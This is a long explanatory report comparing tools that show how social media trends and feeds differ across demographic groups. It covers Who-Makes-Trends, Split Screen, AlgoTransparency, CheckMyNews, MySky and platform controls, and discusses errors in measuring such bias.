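Y is the number of tweets with the hashtag in a five-minute period, and D is 1 if the hashtag is trending and 0 if not. The terms in t allow for growth over time, before and after listing. E accounts for tweets from people who had seen the hashtag through their network, and ξ allows some hashtags to be more popular than others throughout. λ is the effect of listing. Because the model uses logarithms, the estimate of about 0.84 for Turkey means tweets rose to e^0.84, or 2.3 times their previous level. For India, λ was about 0.51, a rise of roughly two-thirds.

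Listing a hashtag increased new tweets by between 60% and 130%, but the starting point was so low that this came to only about one extra tweet a minute, and the effect faded quickly. Reaching the top ten added about 4%, which was not statistically significant. The Turkish result is more reliable because the researchers knew the time of listing to within five minutes. Their times for India could be off by up to an hour, and when they excluded that uncertain hour, the estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

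The study supports part of the idea that a trending list widens a topic's audience. People who found a hashtag through the list were less active and had fewer connections than those who found it through their network. In India, about 40% of their followers had not seen the hashtag before, compared with 20% of the other group's followers. So the list spread topics to parts of Twitter that the campaigns had not reached. But Schlessinger and colleagues did not record anyone's race, gender or age, so they cannot say whether the users in those parts were closer to Twitter's overall population.

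The list was probably also not the main way users found a hashtag. In the Indian data, only 2.5% of users had posted without first being exposed through an account they followed. This figure is probably too low, because all 17 million followers of one party account counted as exposed once it tweeted the hashtag, whether or not they saw the tweet. About 16% more posted after exactly one account they followed had used the hashtag, and some of them may have found it on the list. Even if all of them did, the two groups together make up less than a fifth of users. If the 2016 trends spread similarly, most of the users who posted about them would have joined without help from the list. However, a natural topic may benefit more from being listed than a gambling advertisement or a party slogan, and the study did not measure slower effects, such as journalists picking up a trend.

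More recent work on Reddit also finds that prominence has a real but limited effect. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the site's r/popular feed every two minutes for eleven months and analysed 10,000 of its posts. They compared posts that moved up with similar posts that did not. Moving up at least one place raised the rate of new comments by about 8%, and moving up five or more by about 10%. These figures may be somewhat high because the researchers matched posts on age, rank and comments but not on recent votes. A post that is collecting votes may both climb and attract comments for that reason. They also measured movement within a popular feed, which is a smaller change than appearing on one for the first time.

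### What visitors to the site saw

Johnnatan Messias, who helped build the site, described it in his master's dissertation, *Characterizing Interconnections and Linguistic Patterns in Twitter*, published under his full surname as Afonso (2017). Visitors could type part of a hashtag to get a list of matching trends, or pick a day from a calendar to see what had trended. For each hashtag, the site showed the make-up of its promoters and of its adopters, with the make-up of Twitter's users for comparison. The main page also described the method and the team.

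The paper used a worldwide sample of tweets, but from 1 January 2017 the team collected only English-language tweets from the United States for the site, which gave them more US tweets. This raised the white share of the baseline from 67.9% to 73.05% and lowered the black share from 13.7% to 12.25%. The 80% threshold for black promoters would therefore fall from 10.96% to 9.8%, so a hashtag with 10% black promoters would be below the paper's threshold but above the site's.

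Afonso lists one prominent hashtag for each of 31 days in April and early May 2017, with the number of promoters and adopters the site could classify. Promoters outnumbered adopters in about two-thirds of the cases. For example, #nationalchampionship had 3,376 promoters and 238 adopters. This is further reason to doubt that a place on the trending list usually brings many new people to a topic. However, the site tracked each topic only until midday on the day after it trended, so it would have missed anyone who joined later.

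A few hashtags had the opposite pattern. #fyrefestival, about a luxury music festival in the Bahamas that collapsed, had 32 classified promoters and 1,363 adopters. Afonso suspected that Twitter had chosen to give well-known events more visibility. A rule that looks for sudden growth could also have picked up the hashtag early, without anyone at Twitter intervening. In such cases, the promoters are a poor guide to who eventually joined the conversation, so it helped that the site showed promoters and adopters side by side.

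The main page showed examples that the team had picked by hand for their high gender, racial or age bias. For instance, women made up 84% of the promoters of #thebachelor, and black users made up 58% of the promoters of #neweditionbet. These extreme examples made the idea easy to grasp, but they could also give visitors an exaggerated impression of the typical trend. The dissertation gives #nationalloveyourpetday as an example of high age bias, but each age group's share of the promoters was within about one percentage point of the baseline. The gap was in gender, as 71.5% of the promoters were women.

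The dissertation calls the site "real-time", but the team updated it only every two days because they needed tweets from the day before and the day after a hashtag trended. That was fast enough for a researcher, or for a journalist writing about the previous week. But an editor deciding whether to report a trend that afternoon would have found nothing about it on the site, and the correct-reading argument applies most to such editors.

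It is not known how many people used Who-Makes-Trends. The paper and the dissertation's account of the site give no visitor numbers, and neither does the closing notice that Chakraborty and colleagues left on the site after Twitter restricted free data collection in 2023. None of these sources describes a test of whether seeing the site's figures changed how users judged a trend.

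## What other designs have been tried?

Who-Makes-Trends could use a single list of US trends, but builders who wanted to study personalised feeds had no such list. Some paid people to share what they saw, and others used automated viewers. Another group of tools shows people their own feed or contacts. The newest design, MySky on Bluesky, is a feed whose ranking rules users can see and change.

### Split Screen: the feeds of a paid panel

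An early project, the Wall Street Journal's Blue Feed, Red Feed (2016), simulated liberal and conservative Facebook feeds rather than showing real people's feeds. The reporter Jon Keegan used Facebook's own data on what 10 million US users had shared over six months. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* recounts that the newspaper took the news sources most closely aligned with the most partisan users and displayed them side by side.

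Keegan later joined The Markup, which collected real feeds in a project called Citizen Browser. A survey company invited a sample of US adults, and The Markup paid those who joined. Each panelist installed a program on a desktop or laptop and signed in to Facebook through it. One to three times a day, the program automatically opened Facebook and saved the home page, along with the groups and pages Facebook suggested. Software removed names, photographs, comments and other identifying details before anyone at the newsroom could see the files, and deleted the raw data after a month.

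The program measured exposure, meaning what Facebook put on the page, but did not record what panelists clicked or read. Because it loaded the page itself, a panelist may never have looked at the posts it saved.

Split Screen, which The Markup launched in March 2021, turned these captures into a public comparison. Over the three months before the launch, 2,601 people had contributed data. They had stated their own gender, age and vote, so The Markup did not have to guess these from profile pictures as Who-Makes-Trends did. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* gives the size of each group:

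| Pair | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in 2020 | 1,659 Biden voters | 674 Trump voters |
| Generation | 592 Millennials (born 1981–1996) | 807 Boomers (born 1946–1964) |
| Gender | 1,542 women | 1,058 men |

A reader chooses a pair and sees two columns of content, one for each side. The columns can show news sources, posts that link to news, hashtags or groups that Facebook recommended. Only the top seven posts in each capture count.

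For each item, The Markup divides the number of panelists in a group who were shown it by the total number of panelists in that group during the period, normally two weeks. It then subtracts one group's percentage from the other's. In its example, 5% of Trump voters and 11% of Biden voters see an item, so the gap is 6 percentage points. The page lists the items with the largest gaps first.

A dial under each item shows the gap. The needle points straight up when there is no gap and leans towards the group that saw the item more. The Markup set the dial's limit using 17,332 gaps from the first three months. The median gap was 3 points, and The Markup's statistical rule treated anything above 17 points as an outlier, so the needle stops there. If the needle moves in proportion to the gap, the 6-point gap in the example would move it only about a third of the way to the limit, even though that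 gap is twice the median.

Subtraction also treats some very different cases alike. An item that reached 45% of one group and 51% of the other would get the same dial as one that reached 5% and 11%. The two groups had nearly the same chance of being shown the first item, but for the second, one group's chance was less than half the other's. Only the second would count as under-representation under the 80% rule that Who-Makes-Trends used. Subtraction can also make a one-sided audience look nearly balanced. In a screenshot that The Markup published, the needle leans only slightly for an NPR story that reached 2.7% of Biden voters and no Trump voters. Still, subtraction is a sensible choice for a small panel, because when only a handful of people have seen an item, one more viewer can double the ratio but barely changes the difference.

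The Markup also shows an item only if it reached at least seven panelists or 1% of the two groups combined, whichever is larger. This prevents one person's unusual feed from producing a prominent result.

However, when one group is larger, the minimum is harder to meet for stories that only the smaller group receives. Suppose that 300 Biden voters and 100 Trump voters contribute data in a two-week period. A story that only Biden voters receive qualifies once it reaches 2.3% of them, but a story that only Trump voters receive must reach 7% of them. The smaller group's minor stories are therefore excluded, and those that remain show large gaps between the groups. The Markup's panel had about two and a half Biden voters for every Trump voter, so the effect may have been considerable.

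Readers could easily think the feeds differed more than they did, because ranking items by the gap between the two groups puts the most lopsided ones first and hides those that both groups saw equally often. The Markup warned that the items shown were not necessarily the ones its panelists saw most. It also found that news made up only 37% of the links at the top of their feeds.

The gaps do not show that Facebook's software treated the groups differently. The Markup did not record the panelists' friends or the Facebook groups they had joined, and it counted a news story the same way whether a publisher or a friend had posted it. Trump voters may see more of a conservative site because their friends share it. The Markup warns readers on the page not to take the results as evidence of targeting.

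The Markup's *Split Screen* (2021) is now an archive covering December 2020 to June 2022. Readers can choose a four-week period to view.

### AlgoTransparency: automated viewers

Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, began tracking them from outside the company in 2016. His project, AlgoTransparency, needed no volunteers because a program acted as the viewer. According to AlgoTransparency, the program searched YouTube for a candidate's name, then clicked on the first recommended video six times in a row, which anyone can also try by hand. It repeated this many times and averaged the results. It used an account with no viewing history, so YouTube could not base its suggestions on past behaviour. The project also published its code, so others could change the search or the number of steps.

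For the 2017 French presidential election, the program followed the top three recommendations at each of six steps, according to the project's own account in MediaShift (2017). If it took all three from every video, one starting video would lead to 3 videos at the first step, 9 at the second and 729 at the sixth. Many of these would be repeats. The method measures this repetition because a video that appears on many different paths is one that YouTube recommends often.

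The program searched for each of the 11 candidates once a day. The team kept the 1,542 most recommended videos from the searches between 27 March and 10 April and counted the candidates' surnames in the titles. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, Marine Le Pen and François Asselineau made up nearly 60% of the mentions. They were named most often even when the search started from another candidate's name.

Whether 60% is too much depends on the baseline. If every candidate had received equal attention, any three of them would have had 27%. The team pointed to opinion polls, in which less than 1% of voters supported Asselineau, making his place surprising. But a minor candidate with energetic supporters may have a much larger share of YouTube's election videos than of the vote. To find out whether the software favoured him, the team would have needed to know his share of all the election videos available to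 recommend.

Counting surnames also fails to distinguish videos that attack Le Pen from videos that support her, since both have her name in the title. Chaslot's analysis of the 2016 US election classified videos by which side they took. More than 80% of the recommended videos favoured Donald Trump, whether the search was for "Trump" or "Clinton", according to a passage quoted in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022). This result is more useful than a count of surnames, but it depends on someone's judgement of what counts as favourable.

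By 2018, visitors to the site could pick a subject such as elections, science or mass shootings and see where the recommendations led. The site also listed the words that appeared most often in the most recommended videos. MIT Technology Review (2018) reported that on 1 April 2018, the words for the search "is the earth flat or round" included "flat", "NASA", "proof" and "secret". The list is easy to understand, but a video debunking the flat earth would also use the words "flat", "NASA" and "proof". Chaslot had chosen the search terms himself, so the site could not show how common such results were across YouTube.

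The method's main strength is that the program has no viewing history, friends or past clicks, so a viewer's earlier choices can't explain its recommendations. Split Screen could never rule out that explanation. The lack of a history is also the method's main limitation, because few real people watch YouTube without one. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, told The Markup that such tests describe the recommendation system's default settings, not how people encounter recommendations in daily life. The results also don't show how recommendations differ between groups of viewers. A builder could give each automated account a different history, but would then have to guess how a typical conservative or a typical teenager uses YouTube.

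Brown and her colleagues combined the two approaches. They recruited about 530 people through Facebook advertisements, gave them a viewing task, and used a browser extension to record what YouTube recommended during it. The participants brought their real histories, while the task made their behaviour more comparable than ordinary browsing would have.

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, dropped the long chains of clicks used in Chaslot's earlier work. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their program took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 recommendations beside it. They kept the 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended most often each day and used software to estimate which of them promoted conspiracy theories.

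This version suits a running tool better because the starting points stay nearly the same, so a change in the results is more likely to reflect a change at YouTube. The researchers also calculated a second figure that, unlike Chaslot's earlier counts, gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos. A conspiracy video recommended next to a clip with a million views can reach many more people than one next to a clip with a thousand.

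AlgoTransparency's site was still online in August 2026 and offered visitors "YouTube, Twitter, and Google data". It used X's old name, which suggests that nobody had revised the text for some time.

### Tools that show people their own feed

Some researchers objected to drawing conclusions from one artificial viewer. The Tracking Exposed project praised AlgoTransparency but did not want to rely on "a single point of observation". It built a browser extension that saved the YouTube recommendations each user received and listed them on a personal page. Friends could then compare what YouTube had shown them.

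CheckMyNews does something similar for news on Facebook. Researchers at several French institutions run it, and Abhijnan Chakraborty, lead author of the Who-Makes-Trends paper, helped develop the research behind it. A user installs the Chrome extension, signs a consent form and carries on using Facebook. The extension records the advertisements the user receives, along with posts that are public or refer to a news article. Its menu shows how many posts and advertisements from news organisations the user has received and how the user has interacted with them, according to Ecole Polytechnique's *CheckMyNews*.

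*What News Do People Get on Social Media?* (Chouaki, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) presents the research behind the extension. Unlike Citizen Browser, CheckMyNews works while the person is browsing. According to the paper, it captures clicks, shares and the articles people read on news sites outside Facebook. It can therefore distinguish someone who receives a lot of news and ignores it from someone who receives little but reads all of it. Collecting this data also makes the tool more intrusive. The project's page describes the data transfers as anonymous, but it also says that the extension sends a scrambled version of the user's ID. Researchers can use this ID to link one person's records together, so "pseudonymous", which the page uses elsewhere, is more accurate.

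According to an older description by the Grenoble Informatics Laboratory, the researchers wanted to find out whether some social groups receive worse information than others. They make this comparison in their own data, but the extension shows users statistics only about their own feeds. Someone who learns that Facebook showed them 40 news posts in a week can't tell whether that is a lot, or whether people of another age received more reliable ones. Adding the average for other users would turn the personal statistics into a simple measure of bias.

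CheckMyNews is still in use. Inria's *CheckMyNews* listing in the Chrome store shows an update on 22 May 2026.

The Max Planck Institute's "What's my info diet?" came closer to including a comparison. MPI-SWS offered it on the same page as Who-Makes-Trends as a way to "measure and manage your information diet", meaning the mix of topics in the posts a person receives. *Characterizing Information Diets of Social Media Users* (2017) compares the mix in what Twitter users post, receive and get as recommendations with the mix in the mass media. For example, if 40% of the posts someone receives are about sport, compared with 15% of newspaper articles, sport's share of that person's diet is 25 percentage points above the baseline.

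The mass media are not a neutral baseline either, since editors also have preferences. But the paper usefully separates what people receive from what Twitter recommends. Twitter is adding to the imbalance if its recommendations are more lopsided than the posts from accounts a person follows, while the person's own choices are the larger cause if the recommendations are less lopsided. Split Screen cannot make this distinction because it did not collect the panelists' lists of friends.

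FollowBias had the simplest display, a single figure for the percentage of women among the accounts a user followed. Most users would probably compare it with 50% without being told to, which may be the wrong baseline for someone who follows mostly professional footballers or nurses. The figure also covered only the follow list, so a user who followed equal numbers of men and women could still see mostly men in their feed if the men posted more often or Twitter ranked them higher.

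### MySky: a feed with visible settings

All these tools observe a system that someone else controls. But MySky is itself a feed, run by researchers at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University. This is possible because Bluesky uses the AT Protocol, an open technology that lets anyone offer users a different way of selecting and ordering posts. Facebook and YouTube do not allow this.

The settings panel follows the order of the software's steps. The first group of sliders controls where posts come from. In a screenshot that DiResta and Kramer published, 30% come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from posts popular across Bluesky. The shares must add up to 100%, so raising one reduces the total for the other three. Another slider sets the maximum age of posts, from a few hours to a week.

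The next sliders control ranking, and by default engagement and constructiveness count equally. An invented example illustrates the effect of moving the sliders, assuming the software adds the weighted scores. Post A, an angry joke, scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness. Post B, a thoughtful disagreement, scores 0.4 for engagement and 0.7 for constructiveness.

| Weights (engagement / constructiveness) | Post A | Post B | Which comes first |
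|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.46 | A |

The score reflects a choice about what counts as constructive. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), it rises for reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and falls for scapegoating, generalisation, moral outrage and toxicity. It builds on software that Google's Jigsaw unit developed for rating online comments. The sliders let users decide how much the score counts, but not which qualities raise or lower it.

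AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a panel headed "Why Am I Seeing This?" that shows where an individual post came from and how much each part of the ranking contributed to its position. The code is also public, but running the whole system independently costs thousands of dollars a month.

The feed had over 60,000 daily users by late August 2026, when its makers changed its name from GreenEarth to MySky. That is a large audience for a research project, though tiny compared with Facebook's. Stray (2026) admits in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that most people had thought the feed was about climate change.

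MySky is very open about its rules but does not measure bias between groups. Suppose its software rated posts by young people as less constructive than equally thoughtful posts by older people. A user could see each post's low score, but the panel would not show that scores differed by age. Moving a slider also changes whose posts get attention, but the user sees the new feed without learning which groups gained or lost.

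### What the platforms offer

Large platforms have recently begun to offer controls of their own. In December 2025, Meta gave all US Instagram users a panel named "Your Algorithm" for Reels, the app's short videos, where they could add or remove interests and watch sample videos for each (RTTNews, *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*). The panel also summarises the main interests Instagram has inferred for the user (Arab News). Meta extended it to Instagram's main feed and Explore page in June 2026 (Сизов, 2026, *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*).

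Facebook got its own version on 13 October 2026. Users add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). They can also open the feature from the menu on a post, and Facebook may ask follow-up questions about what they liked or disliked. Facebook offers to show people what they want, though only "within reason", as Bell (2026) put it in *Don't like your Facebook feed?*

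One reason for that caution is that a written request is only one of several influences on recommendations. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session but that it combines the request with its existing signals, according to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026). A user who asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one has given Facebook conflicting signals, and cannot tell which will have more effect. Trattner, who studies news recommendation, wants an explicit removal to last until the user reverses it. MySky's sliders are less convenient than a chatbot, but they let users set weights, such as 0.5, that have a definite meaning.

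Other platforms' controls have similar limits. TikTok states that its topic settings do not remove a subject completely. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can make a request to the algorithm in a public post that begins "Dear Algo", and the request lasts three days, according to PPC Land. Meta's *User Control* page notes that the controls available in the company's apps also depend on the user's region and device.

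These panels can tell people something they did not know, such as that Instagram has inferred an interest in weight loss. But a list of one person's interests cannot show whether Instagram assigns that interest to women more often than to men who watch the same videos, or which creators' videos it has stopped showing to make room for diet advice. Meta has the data to answer such questions, since it knows the age and gender that users have given and what it has shown them. It has chosen to let users adjust their own interests rather than show them how their feeds compare with other people's.

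X published its code in January 2026 and released more detail that August. The code describes the rule X applies to everyone but doesn't include any particular user's feed, so it also cannot show which groups the rule favours.

European law supports explanations and controls more than comparisons. According to Trattner, Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. In his description, neither article requires a platform to publish what different groups see. But Article 38 could help people who build outside tools. If a panel recorded both versions of a feed, they could use the one without profiling as a baseline to measure how much profiling widens or narrows the gap between what different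 groups see.

### Choosing between the designs

The table leaves out "What's my info diet?", whose display resembled the other personal tools, and adds the platforms' own offerings for comparison.

| Tool | Source of the data | What it compares | What the user sees | Can it change the feed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split Screen | Paid panel | Three pairs of groups | Two columns of content with dials | No |
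| AlgoTransparency | Automated viewers | Candidates, videos and words | Lists of what YouTube recommends most | No |
| CheckMyNews | The user's own browser | Nothing beyond the user's own feed | Counts of news posts and advertisements | No |
| FollowBias | The user's follow list | Women and men | One percentage | Only if the user follows different accounts |
| MySky | Its own ranking system | The sources and scores of posts | Sliders and an explanation of each post | Yes |
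| "Your Algorithm" | Meta's profile of the user | Nothing | A list of interests | Yes |
| X's code | X | Nothing | The ranking rule | No |

No tool in the table both compares the feeds of different groups and lets users change their feed, partly because of who builds these tools. Outsiders can record what Facebook shows to men and women but can't change it, and a company that can change it has little reason to publicize the differences. MySky's makers, unusually, control a feed and want people to understand it. If a few thousand MySky users volunteered their age, gender and politics, the panel could show how each slider affects what different groups see. MySky has more than 20 times as many daily users as Citizen Browser had panelists in its first three months, so it might have enough data even if only a small share volunteered.

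Whether a group view or an individual view is more useful depends mainly on the purpose. A reporter who wants to know whether Facebook shows different news to old and young people needs Split Screen, and one person's CheckMyNews statistics would be of little use. A group average is a poor guide for someone who wants to change their own habits, because most individuals differ from it. A tool could offer both views by showing the user's own figure beside each group's, which would give the user a baseline that CheckMyNews lacks and a personal reason to look at it.

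Builders also have to choose between showing example items and showing summary numbers. Two columns of headlines give a more vivid sense of another person's feed than a percentage does, but a reader sees only a few dozen items and may take the strangest as typical. A number can summarise everything the tool has collected, but readers will find it persuasive only if they trust the calculation. Split Screen's dials are a reasonable compromise, since they show the direction of a gap at a glance and give the percentages on hover. Its ranking is weaker because it highlights the most lopsided items, and including a random selection as well would have given readers a fairer idea of how much the feeds overlapped.

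Keeping a tool running is expensive, especially if it relies on a panel. The median member of The Markup's panel stayed for 42 days and supplied data on only 18 of them. The newsroom therefore had to keep recruiting, and about 95% of the people it approached did not complete registration. Any two-week comparison also included far fewer people than the total of 2,601. Automated viewers are cheaper to keep running because they do not drop out or need payment.

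An archive costs much less, and a historian can still use it, for example, to look up which stories reached Trump voters in the weeks around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But platforms can easily dismiss old results as out of date, and only a tool that is still collecting data can test that claim. When MIT Technology Review asked YouTube about Chaslot's criticisms in 2018, a spokeswoman replied that the system had "changed substantially" since he worked there.

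Letting users adjust their feeds makes a tool more useful to them, but it also makes bias harder to measure. If older people leave MySky's sliders at their default positions while younger people turn up engagement, the two groups will see different posts even though the software treats them identically. A tool that compared their feeds would have to record everyone's settings, or it would report the users' choices as a bias in the system. The same problem will affect any future panel on Facebook or Instagram, because users of both can now specify what they want to see.

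## How can anyone tell whether the tool is right?

A bias display tool can publish a wrong percentage if its software mislabels people, misses many of them, or counts hijacked accounts as supporters of a topic. The percentage may also be based on only a few dozen people. Some of these errors make a gap look smaller than it is and others show a gap where none exists, so readers can't assume that a wrong figure understates the gap. Even when the percentage is correct, readers may blame the platform for a gap that users' own choices produced.

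### Wrong labels

Chakraborty and colleagues tested Face++, the face-recognition service behind Who-Makes-Trends, by asking three volunteers to label 100 randomly chosen profile pictures. Face++ matched the majority's label for gender on 88% of the pictures, for race on 79% and for age group on 68%. The age figure rose to 83% when either age group was counted as correct for people near the border between two. The volunteers agreed completely on gender but often disagreed on age, so some of the age errors may have been the volunteers' own.

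Because the test used only 100 pictures, an 88% score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 80% to 93%. The volunteers also judged the face in the picture, not the owner of the account. If a teenage girl used a photo of Justin Bieber, Face++ would label her a young white man, and the volunteers would have marked that label correct.

Jung, An and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures*, measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They collected the profile pictures of 10,309 people who had retweeted or replied to a large media company, then examined 2,402 in which Face++ had found exactly one face. Of these, 2,039 (85%) showed one person who could plausibly be the account holder. The others showed several people, a celebrity, a meme or a character such as Superman. *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition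 Tools* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2018) found that Face++ identified race correctly more than 90% of the time on several image datasets. High accuracy on such datasets is weak evidence of how many Twitter users the software will describe correctly.

Gender gaps look smaller than they are when software mislabels men and women equally often. Suppose women make up 70% of a trend's promoters and 50% of all users, and the software labels 88% of each gender correctly. It will report 0.88 × 70% + 0.12 × 30% = 65.2% women among the promoters, because it misses some women and counts some men as women. Among all users the two mistakes cancel out, so it still reports 50%. The true gap of 20 points appears as 15.2 points. At this accuracy, the reported gap is always 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 times the true one, so Who-Makes-Trends may have understated its gender gaps.

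Mistakes that are more common in some groups than in others can create a false gap. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested Face++ and two rival services on official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Face++ labelled 34.5% of the darker-skinned women as men. It mislabelled 6.0% of the lighter-skinned women and less than 1% of the men in either group. If two crowds were each half women, software with those error rates would report 47% women in a lighter-skinned crowd and 33% in a darker-skinned one. A tool that compared the two crowds would show a gap of 14 points where there was none.

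### Does this overturn the finding about black women?

Black women may have seemed so scarce among promoters only because Face++ misclassified many of them as men. However, Chakraborty and colleagues also used Face++ for the baseline, so it would have undercounted black women in both groups.

Suppose black women were really 10% of users and 7% of a trend's promoters, or 0.70 of their baseline share. At the error rate from *Gender Shades*, Face++ would identify about 6.6% and 4.6%, and the ratio would still be 0.70. The error could produce a false finding only if Face++ failed more often on black women among the promoters than on other black women. If it missed 34.5% of black women in general, it would have to miss nearly 48% of those among the promoters before a representative group of promoters fell below the 80% threshold. The original study did not test for such a difference.

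Face++ probably had a lower error rate on Twitter pictures than on the parliamentarians. It classified 7.1% of US users as black women and 6.6% as black men. If its error rates had been the same as for the parliamentarians, the true shares would be about 10.9% and 2.8%, and almost four in five black users would be women, which is hard to believe.

Chance is a better reason for doubt, because small groups are more likely to fall below their threshold under the 80% rule by chance. In a trend with 100 classified promoters, this would happen to white women 8% of the time, to black women about 27% of the time, and to black men, a slightly smaller group than black women, about 35% of the time. If chance explained the ranking, black men would have come last. Black women came last instead, so that finding is probably real, although the size of their disadvantage is much less certain.

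### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Face++ labelled about 68% of the US Twitter users in the 2016 data as white. By that count, labelling every user white would have been about 68% accurate. An accuracy of 79% on race is only a modest improvement on this, and it could hide very poor results for users who aren't white.

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked language models to guess people's race, gender and age from single posts. The posts came from 1,000 people who had stated these details in a survey. Anthropic's Claude scored 79% on race, but 79% of the writers were white, so it did no better than a program that always answered "white". It recognised 96% of the white writers and 17% of the black ones. Models from OpenAI and Google declined to guess for most posts, which would leave a tool with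 very few people to count.

*Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users*, a review of 67 studies, found that some had not checked the accuracy of their methods. Among those that had, accuracy ranged from 45% to 93% and was significantly lower for people who were not white.

Mislabelling members of a large group can also inflate the count of a small one. Face++ put Asian people at 18.3% of US Twitter users. Suppose the true share was 8%. Face++ would still report about 18% if it recognised nine in ten Asian users and mislabelled one in eight of everyone else as Asian. Its errors would then affect about 12% of users, well below the 21% that an accuracy of 79% implies. In that case, Asian users' apparent under-representation among promoters might partly reflect a shortage of white or Hispanic people whom Face++ had mislabelled as Asian. Settling this would require accuracy figures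 for each race.

More recent models do better when they can combine several clues. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI models the names, descriptions, posts and pictures of 263 X users.

| Information given to the model | Gender correct | Race correct | Age group correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
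| Names only | 94% | 69% | 35% | 23% |
| Names, description and three posts | 97% | 80% | 52% | 41% |
| All of these and the profile picture | 98% | 85% | 58% | 49% |

The last column matters most for a tool that reports on groups such as middle-aged black women, and even the best version put half of the people in the wrong combination. Most of the age errors were small, with 90% of guesses within one age group of the right answer. The test was also easier than real use, because Yang and colleagues had excluded anyone whose age, gender or race was unclear to human labellers. Models released since then may score higher, but their accuracy is still limited by how much a profile reveals.

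Pagan and colleagues note that guessing authors' traits from their posts is also potentially circular. Suppose a model infers that an author is old because the author writes about politics. If a feed favours political posts, the tool will report that the feed favours old people, whatever the authors' real ages.

### People the software cannot classify

Chakraborty and colleagues could classify only 1.7 million of about 4 million US users, but some of the other 57% probably showed their faces in their pictures. Jung and colleagues looked at 2,488 Twitter pictures in which Face++ had found no face, and concluded that 688 (28%) most likely showed the user. Many of these people had half their face out of view, and others wore glasses or sunglasses. About a quarter of the users with a single detected face had changed their picture by the time the researchers checked. A method that drops everyone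 with a new picture may exclude more teenagers than pensioners, if teenagers change theirs more often.

The missing people distort a result when a topic attracts users who hide their faces. Suppose men make up 70% of the promoters of a video-game hashtag, but only a quarter of the men and half of the women show their faces. For every 100 promoters, the software would classify 17.5 men and 15 women, and report that 54% of the promoters were men. Measuring the baseline the same way would not correct this if male gamers use cartoon pictures more often than other men do.

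A builder could detect some of these cases without knowing anything about the missing people. If the software usually classifies 40% of promoters but only 20% for a particular hashtag, those promoters are unusual in some way, and the tool should warn readers.

### Small numbers

The printed results for #PrayForPeace, one of the Dallas hashtags, probably describe 37 promoters. The paper does not state this number, but it can be inferred from the percentages. Men made up 35.14% of the promoters, black users 2.7% and middle-aged users 5.41%, which equal 13, 1 and 2 people out of 37. Every other share in that row of the table also matches a whole number of people out of 37. A total of 74 or 111 would fit too, but only if every count happened to be a multiple of two or three, respectively.

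If #PrayForPeace had 37 promoters, the 95% confidence interval for the share of men among them is about 22% to 51%, which includes the 46.9% share among all US users. A random draw of 37 Twitter users could easily have had as few men, although the paper describes the hashtag as promoted by young white women.

Small samples can still reveal large differences. The shares for #BlackLivesMatter could come from a crowd of just 14 people, 8 of them black. The interval for black users would then be about 33% to 79%, far above their 13.7% share of the baseline. A reader could safely conclude that black users were over-represented, but not that they were the majority.

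The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the classified promoters are a random sample of all promoters and that Face++ labelled them correctly, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Looking only at the biggest gaps

Split Screen listed the largest gaps first. Such a list can mislead users even with a larger panel, because some of the largest gaps in any collection are due to chance.

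Chance alone can make an unbiased feed look biased. Suppose Facebook shows each of 200 stories to 10% of Biden voters and 10% of Trump voters, and a tool measures this with a panel of 300 Biden voters and 100 Trump voters. For a typical story, the observed shares will differ by about 2 points. But the story with the largest gap, at the top of the list, will usually differ by about 10 points, perhaps 12% of one group and 2% of the other. Readers who saw only the top of the list would think the two groups were being shown very different news.

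The invented figures don't match The Markup's data exactly, because its real panel varied in size and its stories varied in popularity. But the figures suggest that chance could account for many gaps near Split Screen's median of 3 points, though probably not for the outliers above 17. Readers could also switch the live page from two weeks of data to one, which would leave fewer people in the comparison and increase the effect of chance.

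One remedy is to choose the stories or news sources in one week and measure them again the next. Gaps that arose by chance will mostly shrink, while those with a lasting cause will remain. This works better for news sources than for single stories, which rarely last into a second week.

### Promoters who never chose to promote

Who-Makes-Trends counted every early poster as a promoter. That definition would have failed for a large share of the most visible trends in Turkey, where attackers used hijacked accounts to get hashtags listed. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, found that attackers had manufactured about 47% of the top five trends on an average day in the summer of 2019. It identified more than 19,000 fake trending phrases from June 2015 to September 2019 and about 108,000 accounts that had helped promote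 them.

To find out how the attacks worked, the researchers gave their own Twitter account to a scheme that offered free followers and took users' passwords. Over the next six months, the attackers used the account to post and delete 563 tweets, most of which combined a phrase that was about to trend with random Turkish words. In 71% of the cases the researchers could time, every attack tweet was gone before the phrase reached the list, but Twitter's software still counted the deleted tweets.

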